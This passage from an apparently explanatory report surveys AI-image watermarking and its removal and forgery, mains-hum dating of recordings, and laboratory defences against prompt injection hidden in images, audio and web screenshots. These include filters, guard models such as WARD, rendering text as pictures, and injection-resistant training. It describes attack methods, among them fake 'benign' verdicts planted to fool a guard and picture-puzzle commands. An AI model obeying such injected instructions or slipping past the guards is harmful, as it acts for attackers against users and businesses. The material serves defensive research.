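An invisible watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive the loss of metadata. The best-documented large system is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures. After a generator finishes an image, a neural network called an encoder changes the pixels slightly. A second network, the decoder, can then score how likely any image is to carry the mark. The encoder can also hide a payload, such as a code for the company or model that made the picture. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. SynthID for audio hides a comparable signal in the sound wave.

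Somebody has to decide what score counts as marked. Gowal and colleagues compare the new image $x$ with $n$ images known to be unmarked, $x_1,\dots,x_n$. With $f$ as the decoder's score, they compute

$$\rho_0(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: f(x_i)\ge f(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The value $\rho_0$ is roughly the share of unmarked comparison images that score at least as high as the new image. Calling an image marked only when $\rho_0\le\alpha$ keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, as long as new unmarked images resemble the comparison set. With $n$ comparison images, the smallest possible value of $\rho_0$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 of them. A similar comparison with marked images limits misses, and the detector can abstain when the score is inconclusive.

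Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs altered in 30 ways, including compression, noise, and changes to colour and geometry. They set each detector's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of marked images that three of the systems still detected. WAM and VideoSeal come from Meta.

| Watermark | All alterations, random strength | All alterations, maximum strength | Geometry, maximum strength | Combined alterations, maximum strength |
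|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID, partner version | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.97% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 51.7% | 31.2% |

An older method, StegaStamp, survived noise and compression completely but fell to about 15% on the harshest geometric changes, so calling a mark "robust" means little without specifying the alteration. Google designed SynthID and chose the tests, which somewhat favours its system. Still, the margin is wide, and surviving ordinary file handling looks like a largely solved problem for the best marks.

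A detection at this threshold would be strong evidence for the lamp shop. If half of the 20 forgeries in the earlier batch of 1,000 photos came from generators that add a mark, the detector would find about 10 of them and wrongly flag about one of the 980 genuine photos. By contrast, most of the photos flagged by the deepfake detector came from honest customers. But the mark shows only that an AI tool handled the picture, and Young and colleagues note that photo apps may apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. If a photo of a broken lamp is marked, an agent should ask for another photo, or for the lamp itself, before it accuses anyone.

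### Removing and forging marks

A watermark that survives compression and other everyday edits can still fail against deliberate removal. *MarkNull* (2026) reports attacks on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator, using Google's Gemini to check whether the SynthID watermark was still detectable. The watermark survived one existing attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few for a reliable success rate, but they are enough to show that such failures occur. Young and colleagues cite similar results from 2025, by Shamshad and colleagues on images and by O'Reilly and colleagues on speech, in which removal was nearly perfect with little loss of quality.

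Theory also gives a reason to expect this. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts a proof from the earlier work "Watermarks in the Sand" that a sufficiently powerful attacker can remove even a strong mark while preserving the content's quality. The attacker needs a way to make small changes and a way to judge whether the result is still good. Better image models plausibly make both easier to get. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

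Removing a watermark may leave traces that a forensic detector can pick up. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* argues that most tests overlook this, because they count an attack as successful once the watermark detector finds nothing and the picture looks good. Someone who wants to pass a picture off as ordinary has to evade the forensic detector too. This makes removal harder to hide for now, but removal tools will presumably start to optimise against forensic detectors as well.

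A forged watermark can make genuine media look synthetic or give a picture a false origin. In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) studied watermarks built into generators that produce an image piece by piece. Depending on the scheme, they could remove or forge the watermark without inside access to the system. With one scheme, BitMark, they altered authentic images to make them appear to carry the generator's watermark. According to the review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a single marked picture can be enough to imitate or remove some watermarks of this kind. These results concern particular research schemes and do not show that anyone can forge SynthID.

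*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found an easier attack, in which adding a second watermark can erase the first. Whoever marks the picture last can then plausibly claim to have made it, and an agent that takes a watermark's payload as proof of authorship would believe the wrong person. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a mark only if the picture also resembles one in the generator's database of past outputs. That would stop many forgeries, but it would require storing a fingerprint of everything the generator makes.

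Young and colleagues warn that an attacker can query a public watermark detector repeatedly and learn from the answers how to remove or copy a mark. They want safeguards, such as several marks or separate keys, in place before anyone opens a detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the public SynthID Detector, which Google opened in October 2026 for content from Google and its industry partners. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the service bars bulk queries. This slows attackers, but it also stops a shop from running every refund photo through the public site.

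### Mains hum as a clock

Some recordings unintentionally capture traces of mains electricity that can help date them. Mains electricity alternates at about 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country. The exact frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, and the drift is nearly the same across a connected grid. Microphones near powered equipment can pick up the hum, and video can pick up the flicker of lamps. An examiner extracts the hum, plots its frequency over time and compares the curve with a log of the grid's frequency. A match indicates when the recording was made and on which grid, and a sudden jump in the curve may reveal a cut. Hatami and colleagues call these traces electric network frequency (ENF) and see them as physical support for a recording's time and place.

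The method needs time because the drift is small. A basic frequency analysis of $T$ seconds of sound can separate frequencies about $1/T$ apart, so 16 seconds gives steps of roughly 0.06 hertz. Finer estimates are possible when the hum is clear. This audio check was too slow for the power-grid relay, and a faster computer would not help, because a 50-hertz current completes only a fifth of an oscillation in one of the relay's 4-millisecond cycles. Hatami and colleagues say ENF may still be useful for authenticating an operator's commands, where a delay of 15 to 20 seconds can be acceptable.

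The refund customer's thirty-second voice message is long enough in principle for electric network frequency (ENF) matching, but a phone running on its battery outdoors may record no mains hum, and call compression can remove low frequencies. ENF can help expose an old recording presented as new, but a match cannot show whether the manager was speaking. If someone plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and records it in an ordinary room, the new recording picks up real hum with the right date.

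### How many files carry a record, and what the law requires

Google says more than 180 billion items carry SynthID, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), which names OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners. A year earlier, Gowal and colleagues reported a figure of over ten billion images and video frames. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, adds that support for Apple's models is due "soon". For signed records, C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes a new programme that tests whether products follow the standard and lists those that do. These figures count marked items and participating organisations, so they don't show what share of all media in circulation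 carries a watermark or signed record. Young and colleagues expected most files to yield no usable record until C2PA becomes more common.

Some platforms strip metadata on upload, so an agent that downloads a picture from a social network may find no signature even if the photographer signed it. YouTube, by contrast, has used C2PA data since 2024 to label certain videos "captured with a camera", as PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes.

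Lawmakers have started to require marks. Young and colleagues listed the rules and dates below in January 2026, when California was still amending its law.

| Law | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of generative AI mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible | August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers add hidden disclosures and offer a public detection tool | August 2026 |
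| | Large platforms detect and keep provenance data that meets accepted standards | January 2027 |
| | New cameras and recorders offer users the option of provenance data | January 2028 |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Providers label AI content, and nobody may delete or hide the labels | In force |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers tell users when realistic output comes from AI | January 2026 |

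California's rule for platforms may matter most for an agent because it directly addresses stripping, but Young and colleagues find weak spots in the law. It calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which current technology cannot achieve against a skilled attacker. The rule for platforms could also lead them to display unsigned metadata that anyone can edit. A forger who runs an open model at home is also unlikely to comply with a legal requirement to add a mark.

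### When the record is absent

Official guidance treats credentials and watermarks as positive evidence of origin but does not treat their absence as proof of manipulation, according to the summary in *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026). In the shop's batch of 1,000 photos, suppose 5% of the 980 genuine photos carry a valid camera credential and none of the 20 forgeries do. Then 2.1% of the 951 photos without a credential are forged, compared with 2% of the whole batch, so a missing credential is weak evidence of forgery. If 95% of the genuine photos carried credentials, 29% of the photos without one would be forged, and a missing credential would be a good reason to look closer.

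A clean watermark scan is similarly weak evidence. If half the forgeries carry a detectable mark, passing the scan lowers the chance that a photo is forged only from 2% to about 1%, which does not justify dropping the other checks.

An agent's response to a missing record could therefore depend on whether the source always signs. If it does, as with the shop's own camera app or a manager whose orders carry a digital signature, the agent should refuse to act on the unsigned file and ask for a signed one. If an unsigned file comes from any other source, the agent should decide as if it had never looked for a record. It should pay small claims within the usual limits, and ask for the lamp back or send the case to a person when more money is at stake.

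## Laboratory tests of filters that check media before the model acts

When a stranger sends an unsigned photo, the shop can still inspect it before the agent reads it. A filter can change the file to disable an attack inside it, or refuse the file. In *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025) describe a pipeline that mostly changes files. It extracts a picture's metadata and any text in it, scores each patch of the image for signs of hidden content, and blurs the suspicious patches. They report a detection rate of 94%, against 52% for keyword filtering, but one figure for the whole pipeline doesn't show how much each step contributed. Tests of single steps are more useful for that.

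### Checks on the file

The simplest check is whether the file is a picture. A program can be uploaded under a name ending in .jpg, but its first few bytes usually reveal the true format. Accepting only a few formats also keeps out SVG files, which are drawings written as code and can contain scripts or text that never appears on screen. These checks protect the software around the model, but they don't catch the refund customer's printed card, because it arrives in a valid photo.

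Removing metadata takes almost as little work and leaves the card legible. An attacker can write anything in an image's caption, and another program might copy that caption from the file into the agent's prompt even if the model never receives the metadata directly. The shop has to validate any Content Credentials before it strips the metadata or re-saves the file.

### Re-encoding and resizing

Saving a picture as a lower-quality JPEG discards fine detail that some attacks depend on. *DRIFT* (2026) describes image patches, optimised pixel by pixel, that make robot-control models fail at their tasks. Light compression left the attack largely effective on two of the four test suites. At a JPEG quality of 50 out of 100, the attack success rate was 2%, and compression did little harm to the robots' ordinary work. When the attacker included compression in the optimisation, the rate rose to 28.7%,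 still much lower than the rate without compression.

Compression has less effect on written instructions. In three test conditions in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), heavy JPEG compression lowered attack success from 47% to 21%, from 47% to 24%, and from 85% to 65%. These tests did not use attacks adapted to compression. A shop can't compress images much more heavily than this, because its agent may need to read the serial number on a lamp.

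Resizing can even help an attacker, since some pictures reveal an instruction only when software shrinks them. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) proposes ScaleGuard, which checks whether a picture's meaning stays consistent across sizes. It cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of the matched clean pictures, while ordinary image transformations gave little protection. The attack worked mainly under extreme shrinking, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by shrinking pictures less. Its average success rate was 58.75% in the main test but 5.6% at 336 by 336 pixels.

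### Reading the words first

Text recognition can extract the words on the card, and transcription can extract the words in a voice message. A text classifier can then check them. One such classifier, PromptArmor, prompts a language model to judge whether the text contains a malicious instruction. Another method, known-answer detection, gives a model the suspicious text along with a request to repeat a secret string. If the model doesn't repeat the string, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text.

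Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, tested 12 detectors, including combinations, on attacks against web agents. Known-answer detection caught none of the malicious text. PromptArmor, the best single text detector, caught 28% on average, but it caught more than 90% of the explicit instructions that two of the attacks placed in web page text. When the text contained no explicit instruction, as in some misleading image captions, no detector caught more than about 8%. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one set of malicious posts by hand, keeping the intent but removing the explicit commands, PromptArmor's catch rate fell from 70% to 36%.

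The refund customer could do the same with a card that reads "Inspected by staff, full refund approved". A classifier could find the command in a card that orders the software to refund everything, but this card contains only a false claim, and a filter would need the shop's records to detect that it is false.

Attacks in screenshots are harder for classifiers to detect. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran text recognition on malicious images and gave the extracted text to five text detectors. PromptArmor caught 29% of the attacks, and each of the others caught at most 7%. The rates were low partly because some attacks change pixels without adding legible text.

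An instruction can also be plainly visible and contain no words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes picture puzzles that models turned into code. A printer, a waving person and a globe became a program that prints "Hello, World". A cat next to a document became the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file, and a trash can next to a document became a command to delete a file. Text recognition finds nothing in these pictures, but a model that processes images directly can work out the meaning. NVIDIA reports no success rates for these demonstrations, so it is unclear how often a puzzle would divert an agent from a user's unrelated task. The company advises checking what the model is about to do, especially before it runs code or accesses files.

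### SnapGuard

SnapGuard analyses the screenshot itself and needs no large model. It starts with a measurement of how varied the picture is. At each pixel, let $g$ be the size of the local change in brightness. SnapGuard computes the variance of $g$ over the whole picture $x$:

$$\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}[g^2]-(\mathbb{E}[g])^2.$$

An ordinary web page scores high on this measurement because it mixes photographs, text and empty space. Du and colleagues observed that malicious images tend to be smoother. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The researchers treat a score below 4,450 as suspicious, a threshold they chose so that this measurement alone would flag about 5% of harmless images.

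SnapGuard also inverts the near-white areas of the screenshot, which makes faint text stand out, and runs text recognition on the original and inverted versions. It then searches the text for requests to click something, provide a password, visit a link, or change the agent's instructions. The smoothness score and the phrases found determine whether the screenshot reaches the agent.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on eight attacks. The table shows the share of malicious images caught in seven of them, followed by the false alarm rates. The eighth attack, not shown, gave nearly the same results as the visible pop-ups, emails and messages. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, received each image with a question about whether it was malicious.

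| Images | Text recognition, then PromptArmor | GPT-4o | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups with an instruction | 0% | 84% | 70% |
| Malicious posts | 38% | 92% | 71% |
| Visible pop-ups, emails and messages | 76% | 89% | 82% |
| Nearly transparent page elements | 39% | 80% | 80% |
| Web pages with altered pixels | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Product pictures with altered pixels | 0% | 4% | 75% |
| Screenshots containing those product pictures | 0% | 0% | 13% |
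| False alarms, single pictures | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| False alarms, screenshots | 0% | 0% | 14% |

SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average and took 1.8 seconds per image, while GPT-4o caught 55% and took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard's higher average comes from attacks that alter pixels. GPT-4o did better on most of the visible instructions and raised no false alarms. When Du and colleagues removed the smoothness measurement, SnapGuard's average catch rate dropped to 49%.

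The smoothness measurement relies on a statistical pattern that an attacker can avoid, for example by putting busy photographs on a malicious page. It could also flag harmless images, such as a customer's photo of a white lamp against a white wall. The phrase list has a related weakness because SnapGuard doesn't take the user's task into account. "Sign in to continue" may be an attack during a price comparison but a necessary step when the user wants to check an order.

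### WARD

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that receives the user's task, the screenshot and the text of the page's code. Its output includes a short explanation, the attacker's apparent goal, the attack's location and a verdict. The guard is small, at 0.8 or 2 billion parameters, and runs alongside the agent, so it adds no delay if it finishes before the agent does. It took about 2.3 seconds per step, while the agents took 3.6 to 12 seconds.

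WARD's training began with about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms, such as email and messaging services. Slightly more than half were harmless. Many of these had an innocent message in the same kind of pop-up or post that carried attacks in other examples, so the model could not simply learn to flag every pop-up.

The next stage dealt with attacks on the guard itself. An attacker can write a fake "benign" verdict on the page, in the guard's own output format, for the guard to copy. Before this stage, such text reduced the larger model's catch rate to 17% on one set of attacks. Afterwards, both models caught every attack in that set and in four others, including fake verdicts not used in training. In a final stage, another model kept rewriting attacks until they got past the guard, and WARD trained on the successful ones.

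On pages from sites outside the training data, the smaller model caught 99.6% of attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless pages. Both models caught every attack in four benchmarks built by other teams. In ordinary browsing on 802 tasks, they raised an alarm on at most 0.35% of steps. The 8-billion-parameter version of *WebAgentGuard* (2026), an earlier guard that also uses both the page's code and a screenshot, raised an alarm on 12% to 14% of steps.

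These results are far better than SnapGuard's, probably in part because WARD has access to the task and the page code. But the outside benchmarks deliver attacks through pop-ups, emails and posts, which were also used in WARD's training, so the results may not carry over to a customer's photograph of a card. Cao and colleagues did not train WARD on imperceptible pixel changes and acknowledge that it may miss them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks, with up to ten rounds of revision, had an average success rate of about 92% across groups of defences that include SnapGuard and WARD.

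### General models as guards

A developer could also ask a strong general model to check each page. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BrowseSafe++* on 9,175 pairs of pages, each made up of a page with an injection and a copy without it. Most of the injections came from live websites. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall detection score among the general models when it received the pages as text, but it flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of them but missed more attacks. The team also trained a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters on similar pairs. It had a higher overall score than both general models and flagged 1% to 7% of the clean pages, depending on the text format.

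Screenshots were harder for some models. Chen and colleagues' own screenshot guard reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 59% for GPT-5.4 nano, which is not far above guessing. The screenshot test left out the strongest general models, so the results give little indication of how well the best models handle images.

A separate check may help even when the guard and the agent are the same model. In 74% of the cases where one of the 15 models tested followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. A second call to the same model would have caught many of these failures, but it would also have blocked some clean pages.

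A filter can correctly flag a screenshot as an attack but mark the wrong part of it. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) placed text in 9,954 screenshots, some of which conflicted with the user's instruction, and asked six models to mark any conflicting text. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout ranked the screenshots by risk about equally well, but Qwen3-VL-8B both caught and correctly located 43% of the attacks, while Llama-4-Scout did so for only 5%. A developer who used Llama-4-Scout to blur the malicious text would usually blur the wrong region.

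Lee and Choi also rewrote the user's instruction so that it endorsed the text a model had flagged. A guard that compares the page with the task should then withdraw the flag. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 99.9% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model at locating attacks, did so in only 59%. At the lamp shop, a guard like Qwen3-VL-32B might keep flagging the words "refund requested" on a genuine returns form.

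### Turning text into a picture

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter called Pictionary, which turns untrusted text, such as an email or a web page, into a picture of black words on a white background before the model receives it. The filter doesn't remove or block anything, and the user's request stays as text.

The researchers noted that most training in following instructions uses text, while pictures usually appear as something to describe or answer questions about. A model may therefore be able to read a command in a picture but be less likely to follow it. To test this, they gave six models two conflicting harmless instructions, one as text and one as a picture, such as requests for a sentence about a cat and a sentence about a dog. The models were between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the text. When given only the picture, the models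 nearly always followed it, so an inability to read pictures doesn't explain the difference.

They then tested the defence on ten models and two benchmarks. DirectInject hides instructions in documents that a user supplies, and AgentDojo hides them in the results of an agent's tools. They first used seven fixed attack templates. For six of the models, they also pooled attacks from two automated attackers and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task. These attackers could optimise against the rendered pictures, and a test case counted as a success for the attackers if any attack in the pool worked. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models, with untrusted content as text and then as a picture.

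| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo banking tasks, pooled adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |

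This simple change helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a lot, but it gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost no protection once attackers adapted. GPT-5.5, which already resisted most attacks, gained little. Because the results differ this much, a developer would have to test the change on the specific model.

The defence also lowers task success and can raise running costs. Success on multi-step customer service tasks fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points in three models. On software repair, where one misread character can ruin an edit, it fell by 9 or 10 points in two of the three. Images usually use more tokens than the text they replace, and in the team's measurements the total cost as much as doubled.

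Pictionary offers no protection when the attack is already a picture, because the printed card arrives in the form the defence would have given it. The same sentence has less influence as a picture than as text, but a person who controls the picture can still find a version that works, as the success rates of 47% to 85% in *Repeat-After-Me* show. The two findings are therefore compatible, even though earlier research on attacks through images treats pictures as a weak spot.

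The finding also suggests that if the lamp shop extracts the words from the customer's photo to check them, it should keep the extracted text out of the agent's prompt. Otherwise the filter turns the customer's instruction into text, the form that models are most likely to follow. Putting a transcript of a voice message in the prompt may have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues did the reverse and turned text into speech, attack success on two audio models fell from 27.3% to 1.3% and from 50.5% to 15.8%.

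This protection may not last. When the team trained three models on harmless instructions written in pictures, the success rate of attacks in pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train agents to work from screenshots could unintentionally weaken the defence in the same way.

### What a second filter adds

If one filter misses 20% of attacks and another also misses 20%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 4% get past both. That is correct only if the misses are independent. More generally,

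$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=0.2\times0.2+0.16\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% of attacks get through. With a correlation of 1, the filters miss the same attacks and the second adds nothing. A negative correlation, where each filter tends to catch what the other misses, would bring the figure below 4%.

Liu and colleagues combined five text detectors and treated an item as malicious if any of them flagged it. The combined catch rate was 31%, compared with the about 46% that the individual rates would imply if the detectors missed items independently. On image captions with explicit instructions, the group caught 40%, the same as PromptArmor alone. It did better on a set of only 31 malicious emails and messages, where two of the detectors caught 55% and 39% separately and the group caught 71%, about what independence predicts.

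Even when a model checks different versions of the same page, its misses overlap. Chen and colleagues gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B three text versions of each page, and it caught roughly 74%, 62% and 74% of the attacks. If the misses were independent, the three checks together would have caught about 97%. Together, they caught 88%, which is better than any single check but leaves more than four times as many misses as independent checks would.

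Filters often miss the same attacks because many of them look for the same thing, usually an explicit command, so an attack without one gets past them all. Filters may also share a component. For example, five text classifiers that rely on the same text recogniser will all miss an instruction expressed as a picture puzzle, because the recogniser cannot read it. Two guards built on the same base model may share its weaknesses. An attacker who can try several versions of an attack will also keep the one that passes every filter.

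In Liu and colleagues' test, the text detectors' false alarms overlapped much less, so their combined false alarm rate was almost exactly the sum of the individual rates. Together, the detectors flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. Pages averaged nearly seven such items, so Liu and colleagues estimate that the detectors would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages. Requiring a majority of detectors to agree removed all false alarms but left a catch rate of only 6%.

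A second layer of defense helps more when it uses information that the first one lacks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built pop-ups with an innocent-looking "Continue" button whose link downloads malware. The link's address appears only in the page's code, so a check on the link catches attacks that an image filter cannot detect from the screenshot.

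## Laboratory tests of models trained or steered to ignore injected instructions

A single miss by a filter lets an injected instruction reach the agent. Whether the agent then obeys depends on the model. Developers can try to make the model ignore such instructions by adding a warning to the prompt, training it on examples of attacks, or editing its internal activity while it runs. Companies also train their commercial agents to resist injection but keep most of their methods private, so the detailed evidence comes from open models.

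### One benchmark for pictures, recordings and video

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that tests the same kind of attack in images, audio and video. Each item has a user's question, a file that helps answer it, and an injected instruction unrelated to the question. In an audio item, the user might ask whether any vehicles are audible, while an inserted voice tells the model to print ten random letters. Image items use pasted text, and video items use an inserted clip. None of the injections covers anything the model needs to answer the question.

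The test set has 1,000 items for each medium, with one attempt per item. A reply counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, and the attack fully succeeds if the reply contains the attacker's letters. The training examples use different instructions from the test items, so a defence cannot pass by memorising the words, but the format is the same. A model could therefore learn to ignore white panels and synthetic voices without learning anything general about instructions, and it might still obey a handwritten card next to a lamp.

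Hong and colleagues used this benchmark to compare defences on the 3-billion-parameter (3B) and 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts all three media. Both versions are small by current standards.

### Warnings in the prompt

A warning takes almost no effort to add. The benchmark includes a general warning, which tells the model to watch for attempts to trick it into unauthorised actions, and a specific one, which tells it to ignore all instructions in the image or other media. The table shows the share of injections that Qwen2.5-Omni fully carried out in Hong and colleagues' test.

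| Prompt | Audio, 3B | Image, 3B | Video, 3B | Audio, 7B | Image, 7B | Video, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8.5% | 4.6% | 26.9% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 16.3% |
| General warning | 5.3% | 4.3% | 34.8% | 11.1% | 10.4% | 29.9% |
| "Ignore instructions" | 11.9% | 6.2% | 27.1% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 35.6% |

The attack success rate rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, although a few of the changes are tiny. Lu and colleagues saw a worse case with another model, Kimi-Audio-7B, where the general warning raised attack success from 12.6% to 27.9% and cut the share of users' questions answered correctly under attack from 45.6% to 7.5%. They suspect that a warning draws the model's attention to the injected instruction. With pictures, the same warning lowered attack success in two other models, from 25.1% to 10.7% in one and from 8.6% to 1.0% in the other, so a developer can't know in advance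 whether a warning will help or hurt.

The image injections are also a weaker test of a defence than the video injections. The first row shows that the 3B model, with no defence, obeyed the image injections in only 46 of 1,000 trials, so even a defence that stopped them all would show only a small improvement.

### Training on good and bad replies

Preference training shows a model pairs of replies to the same input and teaches it to favour one reply in each pair. *SecAlign* (2024) applied this method to prompt injection in text, and mentioned images and speech as possible extensions. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Meta-SecAlign*. Suppose the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in a document, and the document contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good reply is an omelette recipe, and the bad reply answers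 the yoga question. The original model writes both replies, the first from the document without the yoga question and the second from the yoga question alone.

Let $x$ be the attacked input, $y_w$ the good reply and $y_l$ the bad one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

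Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to reply $y$ given input $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the ratio of the good reply's probability to the bad reply's increases relative to the same ratio in the original model.

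The position of injections in the training data can greatly affect how well a model performs harmless tasks. *SecAlign* always put the injection at the end of the document. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way, it learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's request, and completed 15.5% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Moving about half of the injections to the start of the document raised that to 84.5%.

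Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPO* that the loss keeps the new model close to the original model, $\pi_0$, on attacked inputs, where $\pi_0$ behaves badly. Their fix is to compute $\pi_0$ on the clean version of the input.

### Steering the model's activity

ARGUS edits a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without changing its weights. Lu and colleagues recorded these activations for replies that obeyed the user and replies that obeyed the attacker. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two apart. In most layers, the probe was correct nearly 100% of the time.

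The probe gives an activation $a$ the score $w\cdot a+b$, which is positive when the model is following the attacker. To push the score down, ARGUS subtracts a multiple of $w$:

$$a'=a-\alpha w,\qquad \alpha=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{w\cdot a+b+\tau}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right).$$

This moves the score to $-\tau$, a typical value for replies that obey the user, and doesn't change the activation if the score is already there. The first token of each reply gets a fixed shift instead.

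Steering too strongly makes the model worse at answering, and some directions do so even at moderate strength. Lu and colleagues found that several different directions separate the two behaviours, so they searched for the combination that best preserved correct answers. ARGUS also has a detector that turns steering on only when the input seems to contain an injection, and a final check that replaces the reply with a refusal if the model still seems to be obeying the attacker.

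In Lu and colleagues' own tests, at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded against ARGUS, which added only 3 to 6 milliseconds per item. Kimi-Audio answered 58.0% of questions correctly on attacked recordings, compared with 65.7% on clean ones. On pictures, ARGUS did slightly worse than an image editor told to delete the injected text, but the editor took about 13 seconds per picture, and a similar tool for video took more than nine minutes per clip.

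### Learning from a copy that receives a blank

A reply can follow both the user's request and an injected instruction. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked for an explanation of biodiversity and an injection asked for an extra sentence about winter. A model trained with Meta-SecAlign explained biodiversity properly, then added the sentence. Preference training labels a whole reply as good or bad, so it cannot precisely correct one that is only partly wrong.

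SecOPD gives feedback on every token. The model in training replies to the attacked text. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same task without the injection and calculates the probability of each token in that reply. Training encourages tokens to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the model did, and discourages those to which it assigns a lower one. This keeps the words about biodiversity and makes the sentence about winter less likely.

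Hong and colleagues' method, ERASE, trains a model to ignore instructions injected into images, audio and video. A frozen copy of the model receives the attacked file with only the injection replaced, by a white patch in a picture, silence in a recording, or black frames in a video. The model being trained receives the attacked file with the injection intact and learns to match the copy's next-token predictions.

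The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

It is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Let $x$ be the user's question with the attacked file, $\bar{x}$ the question with the blanked file, and $y_{<t}$ the reply up to token $t$. The training loss is

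$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid\bar{x},y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The model writes a reply $y$ to the attacked input. At each token, the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the one the original model would make with the injection blanked out, then averages this difference over the reply and the training examples. ERASE compares the probabilities of every possible next token, whereas SecOPD scores only the token the model wrote. When Hong and colleagues limited the feedback to the written token, the 3B model's accuracy on attacked recordings fell from 60.1% to 53.1%.

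They also tried giving the copy the original recording instead of the blanked one. Accuracy under attack barely changed, but the model then got 22.1% of words wrong when transcribing ordinary speech, compared with 8.8% after training with the blanked recording. An inserted voice makes a recording longer, and replacing it with silence keeps that length, so the copy and the model receive files with the same timing.

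The developer has to know where the injection is to blank it during training. Once trained, the model takes the file as it comes.

### Stopping the attack and answering the question

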